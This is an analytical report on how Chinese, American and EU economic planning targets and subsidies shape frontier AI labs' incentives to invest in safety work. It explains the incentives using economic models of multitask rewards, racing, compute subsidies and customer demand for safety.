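# How State Economic Planning Targets Affect Frontier AI Labs' Incentives to Invest in Safety

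## What the plans aim for and what counts as safety investment

A state planning target for artificial intelligence, or plan target, is a goal that a government publishes for how fast the AI industry should grow, how widely people and firms should use AI, or how many chips, data centres and power plants should support it. The goal need not include a number or a date. A plan target for how widely people use AI is a deployment target. China sets plan targets in its Five-Year Plans and its 2025 "AI Plus" policy. The United States has the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories, and the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The European Union has the AI Continent Action Plan, the Apply AI Strategy and an adoption goal for 2030.

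Only a few companies build the models that these governments want everyone else to adopt. A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual Western examples, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu are among the Chinese companies closest to that level. Frontier labs also do much of the work of finding out whether their models are dangerous and making them less so. Plan targets might draw money and people away from that work, fund more of it, or make no difference. No study has measured the effect directly, so it has to be inferred from indirect evidence, and those inferences can easily go wrong without a clear definition of what would count as an effect.

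### Safety investment and its parts

Safety investment is the money, staff time and computing power a lab spends on finding, measuring and reducing the harm a model could do. Four kinds of work make up most of it.

Alignment research aims to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody tested. Much of it is basic science. Interpretability researchers, for instance, study a model's internal computations to learn why it gave a particular answer. In dangerous-capability testing, staff or outside specialists check before a release whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Safeguards against misuse are meant to keep users from exploiting such capabilities. Labs filter questions and answers, close abusers' accounts, and train models to refuse some requests. Security for the model's weights protects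 the billions of numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. A thief who copies the weights can remove most of the other protections.

The boundary of safety investment is unclear because some work serves both safety and commercial goals. Training a model to follow instructions reduces harm and also makes the product easier to sell. Securing a model's weights against theft protects the public and also keeps them from competitors. A lab could honestly count the whole cost of either as safety spending, or none of it. This leaves room for relabelling, which means reporting existing work under a new name to meet a target or qualify for money. For public money, the test is additionality, which is how much of the funded work would not have happened otherwise. If a lab takes a grant for tests it had already budgeted for, its annual report can truthfully list them as publicly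 funded safety work, even though the additionality is zero.

### Amounts, shares and causes

Suppose a lab spends 100 on research and development, including 5 on safety, and some years later spends 200, including 7 on safety. Its safety investment has risen by 40%, but its safety share, meaning safety investment divided by total research and development spending, has fallen from 5% to 3.5%. The lab would probably publicize the rise in investment rather than the fall in share. It would have had to spend 10 on safety to keep the share at 5%.

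A plan target causes absolute crowding out when it reduces the amount of safety investment. It causes share crowding out when it reduces the safety share, even if the amount rises. Crowding in happens when a plan target, or the public money attached to it, increases the amount.

These definitions cover only changes that happen because of the target, which are hard to identify. The lab in the example might have grown anyway, so it should be compared with the lab as it would have been without the target, which nobody can observe. Suppose it would have reached 150 and kept 5% for safety, which is 7.5. The target then reduced safety spending by 0.5, which is absolute crowding out even though the safety budget rose by 40% over the period. Suppose instead that it would have reached only 120, with 6 for safety. The target then added 1 to the safety budget but lowered the share from 5% to 3.5%, so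 it caused both crowding in and share crowding out. Both cases would produce the same before-and-after figures in the lab's accounts.

Whether the amount or the share matters more depends on the work. If researchers can solve an alignment problem once and apply the solution to every later model, the amount matters more, because a lab that doubles in size does not need to solve the problem twice. But each new model needs its own tests, and users in each new market will try things that earlier users did not. For testing and misuse safeguards, a falling share therefore probably means less thorough coverage.

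### China: a rate without a denominator

The Chinese government's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, which the national legislature approved in March 2026, has a table of twenty headline indicators, none of them specific to AI. The closest is the value added by the core industries of the digital economy, which is meant to rise from 10.5% of GDP in 2024 to 12.5% in 2030. With GDP now above 140 trillion yuan, two percentage points are about 2.8 trillion yuan, most of which will be unrelated to frontier labs. Another target is for nationwide research and development spending to grow by more than 7% a year.

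Both of those indicators are "anticipatory" rather than binding. Eight of the twenty are binding: average years of schooling, five environmental measures, and the capacity to produce grain and energy. In the plan's closing chapter, the Chinese government promises to divide up and assign responsibility for the binding indicators. For industrial development, including the growth goal nearest to AI, it promises only a favourable policy and legal environment. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, from the newsletter aisafetychina (2026), reports that Zheng Shanjie, the minister who heads the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency), cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030. That figure is not one of the twenty indicators.

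The numbers that people quote come from an earlier document, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the "AI Plus" opinions that China's State Council issued in August. Under the opinions, the penetration rate of new-generation smart terminals and AI agents should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Smart terminals are devices such as connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, home appliances and wearables. Agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025), a summary on the Chinese government's English website, also applies the rate to terminals and agents. Some press reports have wrongly presented these figures as shares of the Chinese economy.

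It is unclear what the percentages refer to. The United States Studies Centre (USSC) in Sydney pointed out that the policy came with no guidance on how to measure penetration. The Chinese original, the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), does little to clarify this. It uses the same term for both years, roughly "application penetration rate", but the English translation switches from "penetration" to "adoption", which makes it look as if there were two measures. The original also has a character meaning "and others" after terminals and agents, so the list of things to count is open-ended.

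The target could be read in at least four ways: the share of households that own a device with AI built in, the share of new phones and cars sold with AI built in, the share of firms that use an agent for anything, or the share of work in the six priority fields that agents do. In a city where every new phone ships with an assistant and no factory uses AI, the second reading gives 100% and the last gives close to zero. On the loosest readings, phone makers could meet the target through ordinary replacement sales, without any lab changing its plans. On the strictest, Chinese firms would have to trust agents with real work by 2027, which would press labs to ship agents quickly and to make them dependable enough that factory managers would keep using them.

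Local governments have set higher targets for the penetration rate even though it is vaguely defined. The Chongqing municipal government's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), a local version of AI Plus, targets a rate above 70% in 2026, a year ahead of the national schedule, and above 80% in 2027. Its five-year AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), issued in July 2026, targets a rate above 90% by 2030 and core "intelligent economy" industries worth more than 250 billion yuan. The same sentence of the plan also calls for a "basically" sound safety governance system.

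### What the Chinese plans promise on safety

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, meaning protection from accidents, and security, meaning protection from enemies. The translator of the AI Plus opinions chose between them case by case. In the digital chapters of the Chinese government's *14th Five Year Plan*, which covered 2021 to 2025, the relevant passage is a single phrase about speeding up innovation in AI *anquan* technology. One English version uses "security" and aisafetychina uses "safety". "Security" fits the context better because the phrase appears in a section on cybersecurity, between research on key cybersecurity technologies and the competitiveness of the cybersecurity industry. Nothing in it points to alignment research or tests for dangerous capabilities.

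The AI Plus opinions go further, with a whole item on *anquan* (safety or security). In it, China's State Council calls for work to prevent risks from black-box models, hallucinations (confident false statements by a model) and algorithmic bias, and for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. In Chapter 14 of the 15th plan, the Chinese government also promises a risk management system for the full lifecycle of AI, with a framework for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It promises to strengthen existing rules too, including those on algorithm registration and security assessments. aisafetychina traces the wording to remarks by Xi Jinping at a Politburo study session in April 2025 and considers the subject a significantly higher priority than in the last plan, but notes that the plan names few risks. The concrete ones are data abuse, deepfakes and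 privacy breaches.

The list only partly matches the four kinds of safety work. It covers misuse safeguards quite well. Early warning and emergency response could be read to include dangerous-capability testing if regulators wanted, and the reference to "black-box" effects recognisably describes what interpretability researchers worry about. Weight security is harder to find. Chapter 12 has a passage on evaluating models, but it comes straight after one on deploying and upgrading them, and the parallel item in AI Plus says that assessment should help models improve. A lab that spent heavily on that sort of evaluation would be measuring how well its model performs, which is useful but is not safety investment.

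None of the AI safety clauses in either document has a number, its own deadline or a budget. Chinese planners do know how to make officials answer for safety. The Chinese plan's chapter on public safety requires Party and government leaders to share accountability for workplace accidents, under the rule that whoever manages an industry must manage its safety, but Chapter 14 assigns nobody that kind of responsibility for AI.

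Some ministers have been firmer in person. At the 2026 legislative session, Li Lecheng, the industry minister, singled out safety and said AI must "remain under the control of people" (translation by the newsletter aisafetychina, which spells his name Li Yuecheng). The planning agency's annual report called for faster work on a framework to prevent and control AI safety risks. These statements show officials and companies the direction of policy, but no resources are attached to them.

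### The United States: actions more than numbers

The CHIPS Act is the older of the two American policies and the less directly connected to frontier labs. It pays companies such as Intel and TSMC to build chip plants in the United States. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department set a goal for the country to produce about a fifth of the world's most advanced logic chips by 2030. The subsidies come with conditions, including a ten-year limit on expanding advanced production in China, but none concern how AI models behave. The Act affects labs, if at all, through the supply and price of the chips they train on.

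Unlike a Five-Year Plan, the US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) is mostly a list of things for agencies to do. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations across the plan's three parts, which cover innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. Almost none of them has a date. The closest thing to a deployment target is an instruction that agencies give frontier language models, as far as practicable, to all federal employees whose work could benefit from them. The plan doesn't define that group or set a deadline.

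Adoption is nevertheless a central aim. According to the plan, slow uptake, especially in large established organisations, is holding AI back, and it calls for a "try-first" culture. The causes it lists for the slow uptake include distrust of the technology and the lack of clear standards for governance and risk mitigation. If hospitals and utilities are holding off because they do not trust the models, a government that wants adoption also has a reason to want safety work, which weakens the simplest version of the crowding-out argument.

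The safety items follow that logic. The US federal government proposes a research programme on interpretability, AI control and robustness against deliberate attack. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency would lead it, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body and formerly the US AI Safety Institute. The stated reason is that the military cannot rely on unpredictable systems. CAISI would also work with developers to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Agencies would help labs protect their technology from hackers and insiders, and would add AI failures to their own incident-response playbooks. Institutions that receive federal research money could buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers.

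This covers more of the four kinds of safety work than the Chinese texts do, and it names worse dangers, but its commitment of resources is hardly firmer. The only safety item with a number is that CAISI should convene meetings on evaluation at least twice a year. Most of the items direct government agencies, so the resulting work would count toward a lab's own safety investment only if the lab had to put staff and computing power into the partnership.

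The same plan also calls for removing "all extraneous policy requirements" from chip projects funded under the CHIPS Act, and it has agencies consider a state's AI rules when they decide where to send discretionary AI funding.

### The European Union: the safety rules are elsewhere

The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan, from April 2025, is largely about hardware. It aims to set up at least 13 "AI factories" (public supercomputing centres for AI developers) and up to five far larger "gigafactories", and to triple data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 promotes the use of AI through programmes for ten industries and the public sector, and through an "AI first" policy that encourages organisations to consider AI whenever they make strategic decisions.

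The adoption target is older than both. The 2022 decision that created the EU's Digital Decade programme set a target for at least 75% of enterprises to be using cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030. This target at least has a known denominator, since Eurostat surveys enterprises with ten or more employees every year. But as the decision is worded, a firm that rents cloud services and has never used AI counts towards the 75%.

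Europe puts most of its safety requirements in a law, the AI Act, rather than in these plans. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model weights. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these developers. Europe is therefore hard to compare with the other two cases, because limited safety provisions in a growth plan matter less where a law already sets safety requirements.

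| Plan | Targets and dates | Safety clauses | Number, deadline or budget in those clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government: 15th Five-Year Plan | Core digital industries at 12.5% of GDP by 2030; research spending up more than 7% a year; no AI-specific headline indicator | Lifecycle risk management, monitoring, early warning, emergency response; stronger algorithm registration and security assessment | None |
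| China's State Council: AI Plus opinions | Penetration of smart terminals and agents above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030 | Prevention of risks from black-box models, hallucinations and bias; monitoring, warning, emergency response | None |
| US CHIPS Act | Official aim of about a fifth of the most advanced logic chips by 2030 | Subsidy conditions on national security; none on model behaviour | None for AI safety |
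| US federal government: AI Action Plan | 103 recommendations, almost all undated | Interpretability and control research, frontier-model testing, incident response, DNA-synthesis screening | One number: evaluation meetings at least twice a year |
| EU AI Continent Action Plan | At least 13 AI factories, up to five gigafactories; data-centre capacity tripled in five to seven years | Help for firms in complying with the AI Act | Binding dates and fines are in the AI Act |
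| EU Apply AI Strategy | Adoption programmes for ten industries and the public sector | Help for firms in complying with the AI Act | Binding dates and fines are in the AI Act |
| EU Digital Decade | At least 75% of enterprises using cloud, big data or AI by 2030 | None specific to AI models | None for AI safety |

A clause can still lead to action even if the last column shows no number for it. The Wilson Center reviewed the American plan's recommendations as they stood in late August 2026 and found 7 completed, 54 partly implemented, 9 in progress and 33 that nobody outside government could verify. Model testing was among the areas that had progressed. CAISI had published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary evaluation of a third, Kimi K3, with its British counterpart. On biosecurity, the Wilson Center found no government-wide framework with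 the enforcement mechanisms the plan had called for. Neither item had a numerical target, so targets cannot explain why one progressed further than the other. The Wilson Center's explanation is that agencies did best on tasks they could finish by issuing a document.

A numerical target makes failure easier to see. A Chongqing official who reports 60% penetration in 2027 has clearly missed the target, whereas an official told to "improve" risk management can claim to be doing so indefinitely. This gives officials more reason to attend to growth than to safety, but the difference is smaller than it first appears, because an official who can choose the denominator used to calculate penetration will rarely have to report 60%.

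### How a target reaches a lab

None of these targets is an order to a frontier lab, but they can affect labs indirectly through five main routes. The first is officials' careers. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a Stanford collection of expert comments on the 15th plan, describes local governments that raced to build data centres to meet performance targets, often with little regard for demand. Officials judged that way will put pressure on companies too. The second route is subsidies. The 15th plan would raise the extra tax deduction for company research, which presumably makes an hour of alignment research cheaper by the same proportion as an hour spent on a stronger model. The third is procurement, because governments are large customers and can set conditions that suppliers must meet. Charles Sun of Yale reports in the same forum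 that Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips because lucrative public contracts had come to require it in practice. That took engineers' time, though nobody has shown that it took time from safety work. The fourth is regulation, which can strengthen or weaken the incentive to invest in safety. The 15th plan includes "trigger-based regulation". The law professor Angela Zhang explains in the forum that regulators using this approach let a technology run and step in once a concrete risk appears. A lab then has less reason to spend on precautions beforehand. The fifth is the expected prize for being first, which is the hardest to find in any budget because it requires no action by officials. When a government declares a race for global dominance, as the American plan does, a lab may conclude that the leader will get the contracts, the permits and the political protection, and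 that it now has more to lose from a month of extra testing.

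## What formal models predict

Each of these five routes changes a payoff. A lab may earn more from shipping a product, pay less for chips, or lose more by coming second. Economists can predict what a profit-seeking lab would then do about safety, but they must first assume how safety work and commercial work affect each other. Most of the differences between the models' predictions come from this assumption.

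### Two tasks and one reward

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of a worker who has several tasks, some of them hard to measure. The usual example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. Paying more for scores gets more effort on what the test covers, but a teacher with a fixed working day will probably drop whatever the test leaves out.

A lab facing a deployment target is in a similar position. Let a be its effort on deployment and s its effort on safety, and let b and r be the rewards it gets for a unit of each. The rewards include revenue, subsidies and contracts, but also reputation and whatever the staff care about for its own sake. The lab picks a and s to maximise

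b·a + r·s − (a² + s²)/2 − k·a·s

The squared terms mean that each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. In the final term, a positive k means that more work on one task raises the cost of the other, for instance because both need the same engineers and chips. If k is negative, more work on one lowers the cost of the other, as when a hospital agrees to use a model because the lab has made it dependable.

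At the best choice, a little more of either effort gains nothing, so a = b − k·s and s = r − k·a. Substituting one into the other gives, as long as both efforts are positive and k lies between −1 and 1,

s = (r − k·b) / (1 − k²)

A deployment target backed by money or official favour raises b but does not change r. The table shows the effect of raising b from 0.6 to 1.0 while r stays at 0.6.

| Link between the tasks | Safety effort before | Safety effort after | Safety's share of all effort |
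|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 (they compete) | 0.40 | 0.13 | From 50% to 12.5% |
| k = 0 (no link) | 0.60 | 0.60 | From 50% to 37.5% |
| k = −0.5 (they help each other) | 1.20 | 1.47 | From 50% to 46% |

The sign of k determines whether there is absolute crowding out or crowding in. Safety's share of effort falls in every row, whatever the sign of k, because the ratio of safety effort to deployment effort is (r − k·b)/(b − k·r), which falls as b rises for any positive r. In this model, a reward for deployment alone therefore always causes share crowding out, even where it increases the amount of safety work.

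A government could prevent this by raising r as well. With k at 0.5, r must rise from 0.6 to 0.8 to hold safety effort at 0.40, and to 1.0 to keep safety at half of total effort. If r stays at 0.6 and b reaches 1.2, the lab stops safety work.

Nobody has estimated k for a frontier lab, and a single estimate would be misleading because k varies with the kind of safety work. For work that also helps to sell the model, such as training it to follow instructions, k is probably negative. A month of testing for biological-weapons capability delays a launch and occupies staff who could be improving the product, which suggests that k is positive for that work. A deployment target could therefore lead a lab to spend more on reliability and less on dangerous-capability testing, though the tests of multitask theory so far come from other fields. If a government gives a lab more chips, the two tasks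 compete less for them, and k falls.

The larger omission is that the model has no rival labs. Its single lab faces fixed rewards, whereas a real lab's reward for speed depends on how fast its rivals are moving.

### Racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) is an early model that includes rivals. Several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system works. If it fails, a disaster leaves every team with nothing. A team that wins safely gets 1, and a team that sees a rival win safely gets 1 minus its "enmity", a number for how much it minds losing.

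Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and that one of them considers cutting its safety by a small amount. The cut raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by the maximum capability. Winning beats losing only if the system works, and only to the extent that the team minds a rival's success, so the gain is the extra chance times safety times enmity. The cost is added risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in n if there are n teams. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the cost balance, and that gives

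safety = maximum capability / (enmity × number of teams)

with a ceiling of 1. If the maximum capability and the enmity are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the probability of disaster goes from 50% to 80%. Halving the enmity brings the two-team risk down to zero and the five-team risk to 60%.

Officials can change both numbers in the denominator, enmity and the number of teams. A government that describes AI as a race for global dominance implies that a foreign win would be a calamity, which raises enmity if its labs believe it. Local authorities add teams when they each back their own AI company. A safety subsidy, however, has no effect in the model, because safety lowers a team's chance of winning but requires no spending.

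*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first and reaching it safely. AGI is a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms shift towards speed, and both the share and the total amount spent on safety fall.

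In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk only when the number of firms is above a critical level and lowers it otherwise. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, explains that with few competitors, firms can put extra resources into safety as well as speed. Above the critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda says this is because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

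The same chip programme could reduce risk in a country with two frontier labs and increase it in a country with ten, which complicates the usual case for and against subsidies. The result on splitting resources compares different divisions of a fixed total, so it may not apply directly when a public programme gives computing time to a new entrant, because that increases the total.

### Cheaper compute

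Chip subsidies and public supercomputing centres reach labs mainly through the price of computing power, or compute. That price is the subject of Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. Each lab in their model buys compute and splits it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

odds of avoiding disaster = A × (safety compute)^α × performance^(−θ)

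The exponents β and α measure how quickly each kind of work improves with more compute, while A and B measure how productive a lab is at each. When the important parameter, θ, is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe. A lab's chance of winning is its share of the total performance produced, and a disaster harms every lab.

Jensen and colleagues found that when the labs are identical, more expensive compute makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ is greater than α/β. Cheaper compute makes it more likely only if θ is below that threshold. If α and β are both 0.5, for example, the threshold is 1. A lab that uses four times as much compute on each task then improves its odds of avoiding disaster by about 41% if θ is 0.5, but worsens them by about 29% if θ is 1.5. In the second case, a lab that started with a 90% chance of causing no disaster ends up with 86%, even though it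 quadrupled its safety compute.

That lab's safety investment has risen, which makes it a case of crowding in, but the lab is also more dangerous because the investment has not kept up with what the new models require.

A government might prefer to subsidise one lab, perhaps a national champion. In this model, a large enough discount on compute always improves safety. Once the favoured lab's rivals can hardly compete, it no longer needs to put everything into performance and can use its cheap compute to become almost completely safe. But a smaller discount can reduce safety. Jensen and colleagues also point out that the benefit of a large discount depends on labs wanting only to win. A lab that also valued stronger AI for its own sake would keep spending on performance after its rivals had dropped out.

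Suppose one lab is better than the other at turning compute into performance, and either could cause a disaster. The safest way to allocate a moderate discount then depends on θ. When θ is low, helping the weaker lab is safer, because a lab that falls far behind cuts corners. When θ is high, helping the stronger lab is safer, because evenly matched labs push each other to cut corners and the discount relieves the pressure on the stronger one. When θ is very high, subsidising neither is safest.

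Subsidising the more careful lab improves safety only under some conditions. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and one lab thinks safety is far easier than it is, then subsidising its more worried rival is better. When the two labs' beliefs differ only somewhat, the same subsidy often reduces safety. And if the careful lab is careful because it would lose more in a disaster, it is often better to subsidise the reckless lab, because the reckless lab would cut safety more if it fell behind.

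These results come from solving the model numerically at many chosen parameter values, mostly with two labs, and have not been proved to hold in general. The real value of θ is unknown. Jensen and colleagues cite experiments in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew, which would suggest a low θ. But those experiments were done in 2022 with chatbots, and labs have much more to check in models that can work unsupervised for a day.

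### Speed as the thing that crowds out safety

A lab can keep its safety budget intact and still leave too little time for safety research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that every lab spends 5% of its compute on safety and chooses how to split the rest between capability research and serving customers, whose payments do not count in the lab's objective. The model covers the period from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Danger rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge builds up month by month. A catastrophe at one lab wipes out the value of all of them, and a lab that arrives early has a better chance of a commercial prize.

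Gan then calculates how much a month's delay must reduce cumulative hazard before a lab will accept it. (Cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly risks, and when small it is nearly the same as a probability.) Under a common rule that binds every lab, the delay must remove 0.25 percentage points, which equals the monthly discount rate. When three labs decide separately, each counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so the requirement triples to 0.75 points. Competition for the prize adds another 7.5 points, because each month of head start improves a lab's odds against each rival by about 8%. A racing lab therefore rejects any delay that removes less than about 8.3 points, which is 33 times the requirement under the common rule.

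In the model, three racing labs put half their compute into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the best common rule, they take 69 months and the risk falls to about 6%. The safety share is 5% in both cases, but safety knowledge accumulates at a steady monthly rate, so the slower labs end up with almost four times as much.

This also limits what a government could achieve by requiring more safety spending. If it forces every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk under racing falls only from 75.0% to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% for the same share under a common rule on speed. Part of the difference is that racing labs respond to the added safety by going faster. They raise their research share from 50% to 75%, the most the model allows, which leaves no compute for customers. Gan finds a similar response when safety research becomes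 more productive: racing labs speed up, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the improvement. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety pledge from September 2026, and finds that it would not slow the race for the same reason.

The risk rises with the size of the prize and the number of labs. If the prize is a quarter of the industry's final value instead of half, racing labs cut their research share to about 8% and the risk falls to 49%. If it is three quarters, they race as fast as they can and the risk is 81%. The risk is 53% with two labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. One lab that slows down alone achieves 27% of the risk reduction that would come from requiring the same restraint of every lab.

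These percentages are not estimates of real danger. Gan took two inputs, the 18 months and the 75% racing risk, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put exactly half their compute into research. When Gan starts from a 25% risk instead, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%, and the contest explains less of the gap. If the starting risk is below about 12%, or the period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes racing labs put half their compute into research. Under most of these changes, racing labs still go faster than labs under a common rule, and a bigger prize makes them go faster still.

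Gan's labs also commit to a fixed research share. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment and react to each other. A safety threshold, meaning the level of capability that researchers and institutions know how to handle, advances at a steady pace. There is no risk as long as neither firm's capability exceeds the threshold, but if either does, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms do no safety research themselves, so the model covers restraint in development but not safety budgets.

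If the hazard beyond the threshold is low, the firms race and cannot sustain a joint slowdown. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm does better by holding back for a while even if its rival never does. In between, both racing and a joint slowdown are possible. The boundaries depend on profits and on how fast safety advances. In an example with a constant hazard, profits grow at a rate of 2 with a firm's own progress and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's. When safety advances at half the top speed of development, firms can sustain a slowdown only if the hazard is at least 0.5, and racing remains possible up to 1. When safety advances at nine tenths of the top speed, those boundaries drop to 0.1 and 0.2, so a hazard of 0.3 would lead to restraint instead of racing.

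Besides producing results, public funding for safety research could bring the threshold closer, so that firms lose less by waiting. This is more hopeful than Gan's conclusion that better safety research leads labs to speed up. The models differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can avoid risk by staying at the threshold, whereas no speed is safe in Gan's model.

In the middle range, where both patterns are possible, both firms usually prefer the slow one, but neither can bring it about alone. Each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A government could lead each firm to expect the other to race just by announcing a race, without spending anything. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, in which case expectations about governments would matter too.

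The oldest and newest ideas about secrecy in this literature conflict. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that know one another's capabilities take more risks. With two teams and the numbers used earlier, this knowledge raises the probability of disaster from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival knows that it has to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, since a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once and can't respond to each other, so they can use the information only to decide when to gamble. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that firms can respond over time seems to fit labs better, since they release models every few months and watch each other closely.

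### Customers who pay for safety

In all of these race models, safety is something a lab gives up to win, and customers play almost no role. But according to the American plan, distrust is part of the reason adoption is slow, which suggests that some customers would pay for a safer product.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) models one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice. The firms, not the provider, bear the cost of such accidents. The provider still has a reason to invest in safety, because a safer model saves the firms money and it can bargain for part of the saving through a higher access fee. The firms can also add their own safety training to the provider's.

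In this model, when customers rely entirely on the provider, a larger market leads the provider to invest more in safety, but less than proportionally. If both exponents in Tsoy's formulas for how safety data reduces accidents equal one half, doubling the market raises the provider's safety investment by about 74%. If the rest of its research budget doubles with the market, safety's share of the budget falls. The last row of the two-task table shows the same combination of higher safety investment and a lower safety share, but through a different mechanism.

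When customers do some safety training themselves, a larger market leads them to do more of it but does not change the provider's safety spending. Adding customer firms raises the provider's investment whether or not customers do their own training, because one improvement to the model benefits all of them. A target like the European Union's, which counts the enterprises that use AI, could therefore increase a lab's own safety spending more than a target that existing customers can meet by using AI more heavily.

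Subsidies for safety work can also raise total investment, depending on who receives them. If customers already do some of the work, a modest subsidy to the provider leads it to invest more, but customers cut back by the same amount. The provider could report a real increase even though total investment across the supply chain hadn't changed. Subsidizing the customers instead would raise the total. If customers do none of the work, the subsidy has to go to the provider. Minimum standards and fines for accidents increase total safety investment when they are strict enough, but they reduce profits and may slow adoption, which would make a government's deployment target harder to meet.

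Tsoy limits the analysis to everyday errors that more training data can reduce, and excludes catastrophic risk. This matters because the mechanism depends on the buyer bearing the harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) distinguishes accidents that hurt a firm's customers from accidents that hurt outsiders. Market pressure gives firms some reason to prevent harm to customers, at least when customers can judge how safe a product is, but much less reason to prevent harm to outsiders. For example, a travel agency will pay for a chatbot that states the refund policy correctly, but it gains almost nothing from a test of whether the same model could help a stranger make a pathogen.

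Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, also explains why competition can hurt basic safety research. Such research costs about the same whether a lab has a thousand customers or a million, so when more labs share the market, each has fewer sales over which to spread the cost. Rivals can also use the results. Much alignment research has both of these features. More customers therefore increase a lab's incentive to do it and more competitors reduce that incentive, but governments tend to promote both as part of a thriving AI industry.

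### From plan instruments to predicted signs

The table matches the main instruments in the plans to the quantities they would change in these models. A plus means more safety and a minus means less. Depending on the model, "safety" means either the amount of safety work or the chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

| Plan instrument | What it changes in the models | Predicted sign | What the sign depends on |
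|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper compute for every lab | Price of compute; resources per firm | Plus or minus | Plus if stronger models are not much harder to make safe (Jensen and colleagues) or if there are few firms (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues) |
| Cheaper compute for one lab | That lab's price | Unclear for a moderate discount, plus for a very large one | How far apart the labs are, and whether the losers of the race can also cause a disaster |
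| A larger prize for the leader | Enmity; the prize's share of industry value; profit from a lab's own progress | Minus | Little: the race models agree on the direction |
| More entrants | Number of labs | Mostly minus | Armstrong and colleagues find an exception when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own |
| Wider deployment | Reward for deployment; size of the market | Plus for everyday errors, probably minus for testing that delays a launch; the share usually falls | Whether safety work helps or hinders sales |
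| Public money for safety work | Reward for safety; its cost; the pace of safety progress | Plus | Part of the gain disappears if labs speed up (Gan) or customers cut back (Tsoy) |

The prize is the instrument with the least ambiguous sign, while the sign for chip subsidies is uncertain.

Real plans use several of these instruments at once, but none of these models includes both a race among labs and customers who pay for safety, so they can't show which effect would be larger. The numbers in the models are also mostly assumptions.

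Governments can raise the reward for safety along with the reward for deployment by buying only from labs that meet a safety condition. In the two-task model, this raises r and b together. But a purchasing office can only reward what it can check, so the original problem recurs within the safety budget. An official can easily confirm that a lab ran a test before release, but would find it much harder to confirm that the lab's researchers understand why the model passed. If the same people do both kinds of work, a condition that covers only the test will move some of them from research to testing.

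## What earlier targets and subsidies did in other fields

China offers some of the best evidence on what happens when officials can reward only what they can check, because its central leaders base promotions partly on numerical measures. These measures change over time and differ between places, so economists can compare officials and firms that faced a target with similar ones that did not. Nobody can yet make this comparison for frontier labs. The studies concern rivers, mines and tax returns, so they are a better guide to how people respond to a target than to how large the response would be in AI.

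### Clean water above the monitoring station

China's environment ministry built a national network of river monitoring stations in the 1990s, mostly for scientific use, and chose the sites based on factors such as water depth and speed. In 2003 the central government began setting targets for the readings and considering them when promoting officials. But a station only detects pollution from upstream, so a factory a kilometre downstream can pollute the same river without hurting any official's chances of promotion.

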